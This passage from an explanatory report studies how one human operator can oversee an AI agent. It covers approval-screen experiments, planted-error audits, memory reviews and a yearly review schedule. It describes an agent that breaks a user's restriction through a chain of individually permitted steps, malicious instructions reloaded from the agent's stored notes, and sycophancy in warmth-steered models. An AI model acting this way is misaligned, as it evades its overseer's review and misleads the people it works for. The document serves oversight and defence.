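A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced overreliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same research as early evidence that users may like systems with these steps less. That dislike is a bigger problem when there is only one overseer, because nobody stops her from switching off a step that annoys her.

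A compulsory step doesn't guarantee that the overseer will think, either. Islam and colleagues built a tool for reviewing scientific literature that requires the user's decision at several points. After briefly using it, 22 of 63 people said in a survey that they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking, though some might have checked more carefully in a real project.

The operator should therefore use these steps only for requests where she can see why they matter. If she takes two minutes to write down her own view of each request that could cost her $50,000, she will spend less than two hours a year doing so.

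### Four approval screens

A screen can also show the consequence of a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the final request reveals the problem.

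In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, or 960 in total, about requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Adds the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
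| Adds the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the reviewer reads on the last screen that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sees links to the steps that show this. The screen doesn't indicate whether this breaks the rules.

Volunteers with more information refused more harmless requests as well as more unsafe ones, so part of the improvement could be greater caution. But *d*′ rose from about 1.3 with the first screen to 1.8 with the last, so they also seem to have distinguished the two better.

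Most of the improvement came from adding information. The effect of rearranging it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and each group approved 7 of 30 of these.

The volunteers worked for about 20 minutes and knew nothing of the agent's past. An overseer who rarely sees a bad request may stop reading even a well-designed screen. She may also trust a wrong statement of the consequence, a risk the experiment didn't test. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the statement from a separate record of the agent's actions, never from the agent's own account.

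### Changing the bond itself

The operator could also try to become less attached by dropping the agent's name and asking it to write plainly. This would probably have a small effect, since participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were only modestly more attached to warm models than to cold ones. Plain wording also might not make her more sceptical, because the plain assistant in the flood barrier experiment was the most persuasive.

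A better argument for a plain manner is that steering a model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic, so a less warm agent may be more willing to tell the overseer she is wrong. She could still have friendly conversations with it if the software used the fixed form from the attachment test only for approval requests, and kept the agent's name and tone the rest of the time.

Reviewing the agent's memory probably helps more. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads any malicious instruction in its stored notes every time it starts. The operator could read the new notes once a month and delete any she can't trace to a document or a decision, along with any that reveal which requests she seldom checks.

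A full reset is harder to justify. It would discard nearly 22 hours of corrections, and she would have to learn the agent's habits again before she could recognise unusual behaviour. The reset might not weaken the bond much either, since access to past chats had little effect on attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

A temporary copy of the agent without its notes would cost less. She could have it process a sample of last month's requests with all real actions blocked, then compare its answers with the agent's. If the copy flags a duplicate invoice that the agent accepted, she should look for a note that explains the difference. Some differences will reflect useful knowledge that the copy lacks.

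### A year with 40 requests a day

Suppose the caps, the sandbox and an automated reviewer reduce the operator's queue from 200 requests a day to 40. If she spends one minute on each, her daily review takes 40 minutes instead of the current 100. The possible schedule below for the year uses the same rates of $60 an hour for her and her colleague and $100 for outside help.

| When | What she does | Yearly cost | Evidence |
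|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Sets limits and writes stopping rules | 8 hours | Sandboxes reduce prompts; nobody has tested early stopping rules on overseers |
| Each working day | Reviews 40 requests on a screen that shows consequences | 173 hours, down from 433 | One short experiment; the benefit of the layout is uncertain |
| Each week | Has a second person check the request that could lose $50,000 | $870 | Reasonable if the checks are independent |
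| Each month | Answers 20 planted errors and reviews the agent's memory | 16 hours and $1,600 | Airports have tested planted errors; memory reviews are untested |
| Each quarter | Hires an outside reviewer and restores the original limits | 4 hours and $3,200 | New restaurant inspectors reported more violations; restoring limits is untested |
| Once a year | Hands over the queue for two weeks | $1,400 | Common in banking, with little rigorous evidence |

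The $1,600 pays someone else to write the planted errors, at four minutes each. Twenty a month are about 2% of the shorter queue, close to the 2.9% of bags in which the European airport showed false threats. They have to enter the queue after the automated reviewer, or it may catch them first. One month's score is still a rough guide to her detection rate, but comparing one quarter's 60 planted errors with another's would give her about an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 55%. With the shorter queue, a colleague would also review 400 requests during the two-week handover instead of 2,000.

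The schedule adds about 28 hours of her time and $7,100 in other costs, while the shorter queue saves her 260 hours, worth $15,600. The saving is real only if the other 160 requests a day can safely skip her review.

If 1% of all requests contain an error and she currently catches 16% of those, as in the bad version of the sixth month, she stops about one error every three days. If she caught 80% of the errors in the shorter queue, she would stop the same number, but they would be the ones most likely to do serious harm. Another 1.6 errors a day would never reach her, leaving only the caps, the sandbox and the automated reviewer to guard against them. The outside reviewer should therefore draw part of each quarter's sample from requests she never saw.

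One minute per request may also be too little to bring her back to 80%. If she still misses many planted errors after a quarter with the shorter queue, she should look for another cause, such as lost skill or the way the agent words its requests. If she can manage only part of the schedule, she should start with the bank's caps and the restricted logins, which take a few hours to set up and work even in a week when she reads nothing.
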